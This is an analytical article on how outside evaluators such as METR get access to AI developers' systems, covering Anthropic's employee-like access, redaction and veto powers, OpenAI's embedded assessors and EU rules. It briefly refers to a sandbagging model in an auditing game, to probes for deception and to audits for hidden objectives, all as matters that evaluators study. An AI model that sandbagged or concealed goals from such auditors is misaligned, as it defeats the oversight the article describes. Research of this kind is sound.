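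### Employee-like access at Anthropic

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team's six members use company equipment and workspace. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) adds that they can use internal tools on roughly the same terms as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

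This arrangement defines the evaluators' privileges by reference to another group's. In a language like Cedar, a developer could express it by adding the six people to the risk team's group, so that every rule for the team also covers them. Nobody has to predict which files an investigation will need, and METR gets each new internal tool on the same day as the risk team.

The same definition would let Anthropic change METR's access without editing METR's grant. If the company moved a set of sensitive records from the risk team to another department, METR would lose access to them too. Comparing the old and new policies would reveal the change if someone ran the comparison for METR as well as for the employees. Much of the access also comes through conversations, which no gateway can check.

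Anthropic gave up the right to block METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance. Сизов's examples are customer data, material covered by attorney–client privilege and information about model architectures. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it does not reveal the redacted content.

Some of these categories are easier to apply than others. A system can label customer data when it arrives, but the scope of "information about model architectures" is uncertain. The phrase clearly covers the width of a layer. It might also cover the finding that a deception probe works at layer 40 and fails at layer 20, which another evaluator would need to know to repeat the test.

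Anthropic compares METR's staff to the resident examiners that regulators place in the largest banks. It also works with SecureBio and Accenture, and was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Its other evaluators get less access than METR and more limited publishing rights.

### Reviews written under a veto

Five days after the announcement, METR published a review done under the older terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). METR had engaged the reviewers before the new terms existed. They read only the internal version of one Anthropic document, and they call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions. The reviewers made minor changes to the wording and methodology in response to Anthropic's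 feedback but did not change any of their conclusions.

A veto matters even if the company never uses it. If an evaluator writes ten reviews and the company blocks the two most critical, the public sees only the eight less critical ones, and the evaluator can truthfully state in each that the company removed nothing from it. Under the October terms for METR's team, readers would see all ten, with a note wherever a redaction affected a conclusion.

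METR did publish criticism of Anthropic in earlier reviews. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the February 2026 report did not adequately support Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators saw the unredacted report in March and described the redactions planned for the public version. An evaluator who has read both versions can warn readers when a redaction changes the argument.

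### The assessment of 5 November

The first large test of broader access was an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse the data.

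*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR more access than METR had expected, though Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and learned when each had become available to most employees. That date is useful because a model can help build its successor months before the public hears of the model, and some models may never be made public.

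METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main benchmark evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives the figures reported in Bot Mutiny.

| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period | Range |
|---|---|---|
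| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it |
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 (95% confidence interval) |
| AECI, other reasonable ways to analyse the data | – | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis that includes other developers' models | 1.4 times | – |

METR also guessed, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Brinsa adds that the METR team was not unanimous about the doubling.

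The redactions matter because these benchmark figures range from 1.1 times the earlier speed, which is almost no change, to 2.9 times, at which Anthropic makes nearly three years of its former progress in one. METR had other evidence to help it choose between these readings, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions freely. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

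METR could read internal data from across the company, but Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the report. That power is much broader than the set categories for redaction Anthropic had described three weeks earlier. The work had begun two months before the announcement, so the difference may reflect an older agreement. METR's next report should show whether it can publish more evidence under the narrower categories.

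Broad reading rights still gave the public information it would not otherwise have had. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but "not yet by a factor of 2." Brinsa reports that the company was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two was plausible. METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

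In a companion piece, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had the right to redact this review too, but the disagreement still appeared in it.

### The reasons for and against redaction

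Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Its reasoning was partly commercial and partly about safety, since the company was also calling for slower development across the industry. Brinsa quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of METR's conclusions and acknowledged that the redactions made those conclusions harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

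METR recorded this reason without endorsing it, and noted that readers now had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal." The redacted evidence often had several plausible interpretations, so an outside scientist might trust METR's honesty, accept every number and still draw a different conclusion.

Six weeks before the assessment, METR researcher Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, made the general case for publishing evidence in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra argued that AI companies' claims about loss of control are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove, so an evaluator who visits a company and returns with a verdict adds little. Publishing the evidence would let other companies copy safety practices, which they find hard to share in private for social and legal reasons. It would also bring in scientists who do not profit from faster development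 and let outsiders judge the evaluators, so that a company could not easily get away with hiring a friendly one. Cotra accepts that some redactions are unavoidable.

The strength of the two arguments depends on the subject of the evaluation. METR studied what makes research faster, so a full account could well have helped competitors speed up theirs. If METR had instead studied how Anthropic monitors its models for dangerous behaviour, competitors who copied the details would mostly have become safer. Anthropic's reason for the redactions is therefore stronger here than it would be in most safety evaluations, although readers cannot tell how many of them it covers.

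One option is to show the evidence to a reader who does not build AI models. On 27 November the chair of the House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade wrote to Anthropic about the report. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and refused to provide the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that withholding this material makes METR's work hard to verify and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

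White's letter cites the danger of helping other developers, but a parliamentary committee is not a developer and can take evidence in private. White does not explain why a private hearing would be inadequate. A company may reasonably doubt that a committee's members and staff can keep valuable secrets. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning with less risk of a leak, though the public would have to trust two organisations instead of one.

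A release rule agreed in advance could also make more evidence public. According to Brinsa, METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for the acceleration. Readers see only that conclusion, not how close the call was. The company could keep the amounts of compute secret and publish only the ratio of the new growth rate to the old, rounded to one decimal. Competitors would learn little from this ratio about how to train a model, but readers could judge how firmly the data support METR's conclusion.

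### OpenAI's agreements and earlier tests

OpenAI has given outside evaluators early checkpoints since GPT-4. It says that in its external testing, outside teams apply their own methods to reach a claim about a particular ability. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI reported giving evaluators early checkpoints of o3 and the final release candidates. Apollo Research's assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, listed under 9 July 2026 in its *Scheming research*, covered deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared the model with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints.

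A policy can clearly define a checkpoint, and an evaluator can measure what changed between two of them. But whoever chooses the checkpoints decides which part of training the evaluator can examine. Apollo Research has also called for outside assessments of whole training runs, which would need access to records made during training.

In mid-November 2026 OpenAI moved closer to Anthropic's approach and announced agreements with four embedded assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay limits what the public eventually learns less than a veto does, but it can affect a decision just as much. If an assessor finds a fault a week before a model's release and publishes a month later, customers will already be using the model.

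Both companies' arrangements include METR, so its staff could learn the secrets of two competitors. METR's internal rules already restrict information to people who need it. *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes METR's six confidentiality levels, from public to internally siloed. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know which developer they are working with, and they discuss its unreleased models by codename. Employee-like access makes such rules harder to follow, because people who spend months inside a company learn things that nobody has labeled. Under a strict Chinese Wall, the six people at Anthropic could not also work on OpenAI's models, and METR would need another team with the same skills.

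METR had tried a more uniform arrangement in the spring for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Each participating developer gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought (the text a model writes while working out an answer), and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, then wrote the public report after the companies approved what it could disclose. It designed the exercise to be repeated at regular intervals, whether or not a company was about to release a model.

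The table compares the arrangements.

| Arrangement | What the evaluators could use | What the company could do to the report | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's exercise with several developers | Best internal models, with raw chains of thought; non-public information | Decide which non-public information to release | February to March 2026 |
| METR's misalignment review for Anthropic | One internal report | Veto it or redact any part | Published October 2026 |
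| METR's assessment of research speed at Anthropic | Internal data, documents and interviews, unless Anthropic declined a request | Redact any non-public information | 12 August to 29 October 2026 |
| METR's employee-like access at Anthropic | Equipment, tools and colleagues, much as the risk teams have them | Require redactions in set categories | Ongoing, announced October 2026 |
| OpenAI's four embedded assessors | Whatever the agreed scope covers | Redact confidential information; request a delay | First phase, announced November 2026 |

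### Weights, activations and fine-tuning in the agreements

No entry in the table lists operations on a model. Сизов describes METR's access at Anthropic as laptops, offices and internal tools, and White refers to "internal data and documents". Neither mentions weights, activations or fine-tuning, though architecture is among the subjects Anthropic may redact. The most specific privilege in any of the descriptions is the right to read raw chains of thought, which are text.

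The contracts may be more detailed. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, so an agreement that gave it no access to activations would make little sense. At Anthropic, METR's privileges depend on what the risk teams can do. If those teams can record activations at layer 40 or train an adapter, METR's six staff can presumably do the same. A developer could make an evaluator's access clear by publishing the list of permitted operations without naming the objects. An entry such as "May read activations and train adapters, may not export weights" would not help a competitor.

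Employee-like access also does not have to include deep access to a model. According to Brinsa, METR neither requested nor received permission to try the unreleased models for its assessment of research speed. This was a sensible use of least privilege, because a company's pace of research can't be measured from a model's activations. The same access would be nearly useless for an audit of hidden objectives, since the evaluators could not prompt the model.

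### Who decides what an evaluator needs

Under least privilege, somebody has to judge what access a task needs. Under an agreed scope, the company and the evaluator negotiate that access, and the company can refuse. Under employee-like access, the evaluators decide for themselves what to look at, within the limits that apply to employees.

Let N be the privileges that an investigation turns out to need, S the agreed scope and R the privileges of the company's own risk team. An evaluator with an agreed scope lacks whatever is in

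N \ S,

which means everything in N that is not in S. An evaluator with the same access as the risk team lacks only N \ R, but also holds R \ N, privileges that the investigation never uses and that a thief could exploit.

A company that wanted a good result could leave the most revealing privileges out of S without acting in bad faith. For Cedar, the sandbagging model in the auditing game, a scope based on the transcripts would have left out activations. The evaluator is also in a weak position to argue for more access, because it has to explain why it needs information it has not seen.

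Parity between insiders and outsiders avoids most of this argument. The company has already decided what its own staff need in order to assess risk, and had no reason to make that set too small. If outsiders get the same set, any remaining difference between their conclusions and the company's comes from judgement or incentives and not from information. Parity is also easy to check. The condition is

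R ⊆ E,

where E stands for the evaluator's privileges, and a policy checker can test it every time either side's access changes.

Under this rule, the evaluator cannot fine-tune a model if the risk team cannot, so both may miss the same hidden ability. The rule also fits poorly with least privilege, since the six METR staff will hold many privileges they never use. It still leaves some decisions to the company, as Anthropic could decline requests in the assessment of research speed. A public count of declined requests, with a reason for each, would show whether this power mattered.

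Access of any kind does little good if the evaluator is unsuited to the job. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (September 2026), Gyges argued that METR lacks independence and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has. On independence, Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of them. Accountants with comparable ties to a client would probably have to withdraw from the audit.

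METR has some protection against financial pressure. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of the leading ones. But it uses significant amounts of free tokens from the companies, for research as well as evaluations, so it has something to lose if it upsets them. Its published disagreements with Anthropic suggest that it doesn't simply approve what it is shown, though an evaluator without friendly ties to the company might have been more critical.

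The staffing objection is easier to measure. METR's study took about 27 person-weeks, with two and a half people working for eleven weeks. The blue team in the auditing game spent about four person-weeks on the first phase of its investigation, in which it had to classify five models. METR's effort was therefore large for a study of one question, but it is small for a continuing check on a company that trains new models all the time. Even six people would have to limit themselves to a few subjects.

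Gyges's strongest argument is about authority. The September promise, which Gyges quotes from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a unilateral commitment to ongoing access. The October terms removed Anthropic's veto over individual reports but not its power to end the arrangement. Bank examiners, by contrast, have access by law, and a bank cannot end it. METR used to claim less for its work than the comparison with banks implies. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that METR had not intended to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight.

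Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said in remarks summarised by EconoTimes that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Hugging Face was in talks with Anthropic about becoming an evaluator, but the point about repeatability does not depend on that, because fifteen interviews and redacted data are hard for anyone to repeat.

### What the EU Code asks for

If neither the company nor the evaluator should make the final decision about what access an evaluator needs, a regulator could set the standard. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to such a standard. Companies sign it voluntarily and can use it to show that they comply with the binding duties in the AI Act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

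Under the Code, developers of the most capable models should have qualified outsiders evaluate them unless, for example, the developer cannot find a suitable evaluator or the model is similar to one already shown to be safe. Evaluators should have appropriate access, information and time. The Code lists activations, gradients and logits as forms of access that may be appropriate, and fine-tuning as a way to bring out a model's abilities. It describes at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. Signatories also agree not to train their models on outside evaluators' prompts and the models' replies without permission, which corresponds to part of the fourth property in the hypothetical audit.

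The number of days is the only one of these requirements precise enough for a machine to check. If a developer gave an evaluator 20 days of access to an ordinary chat window and called this appropriate, the two could argue indefinitely about whether the developer had kept its promise. METR's assessment at Anthropic ran for about 55 working days, well above the required number, though METR was studying the company's research and not testing one model.

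The evidence on what tests require could help define "appropriate" more precisely. For example, a developer that commissions a search for hidden objectives could treat control over the exact tokens as the minimum, because the most successful techniques in *AuditBench* depended on it. The developer could treat activations as necessary only for questions that text cannot settle, such as whether a model recognizes a test without saying so. These requirements would need regular revision because the comparisons come from altered models and the tools are improving.

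### Access levels and minimum conditions

Charnock and colleagues wrote their proposal of January 2026 to fill the same gap. They treat model access, information about the model and the time allowed as separate questions, then combine the first two into three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial |
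| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive |

They believe the levels correspond to the different standards of appropriate access in the Code, though the Code does not use the levels. If regulators adopted this interpretation, a developer could no longer offer only a chat window and a short fact sheet where the Code calls for more.

The levels fit METR's assessment poorly. METR's staff had information about unreleased models that went far beyond AL1, but no access to the models themselves, which is less than AL1 provides. Conversely, a developer could let an evaluator run a probe at layer 40 inside an enclave without telling her anything about how it trained the model. Charnock and colleagues' separate scales describe both cases better than their combined levels do. A contract could state the position on each scale and then list the privileges.

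AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, sets minimum conditions for independence and transparency as well as access. The November assessment ran into trouble on these subjects. AL3 access would have given METR more to read, but no access level would have stopped Anthropic from redacting that material. Hurel and colleagues, whose matrix rates the risks of each type of access, focus on security controls that a company can attach to a grant so that wider access does not have to increase exposure.

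### The legal position

The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act is binding. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either to check the developer's compliance when other information is not enough or to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole. It can request access to the model through an API or by other technical means, including source code. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

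In these cases the Commission decides whether access is needed, and the company being assessed cannot simply decline. The right to request access belongs to the Commission and its appointed experts, so an evaluator such as METR cannot invoke it to demand activations or have a redaction lifted. METR discloses that it has a small contract to advise the European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, on methods for assessing loss of control. It could therefore influence what the Commission requests.

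The other commitments are only promises by the companies. Anthropic and other companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei has proposed principles for AI safety legislation, including a limit on how fast AI systems may improve themselves. White describes Anthropic's steps towards these principles as voluntary.
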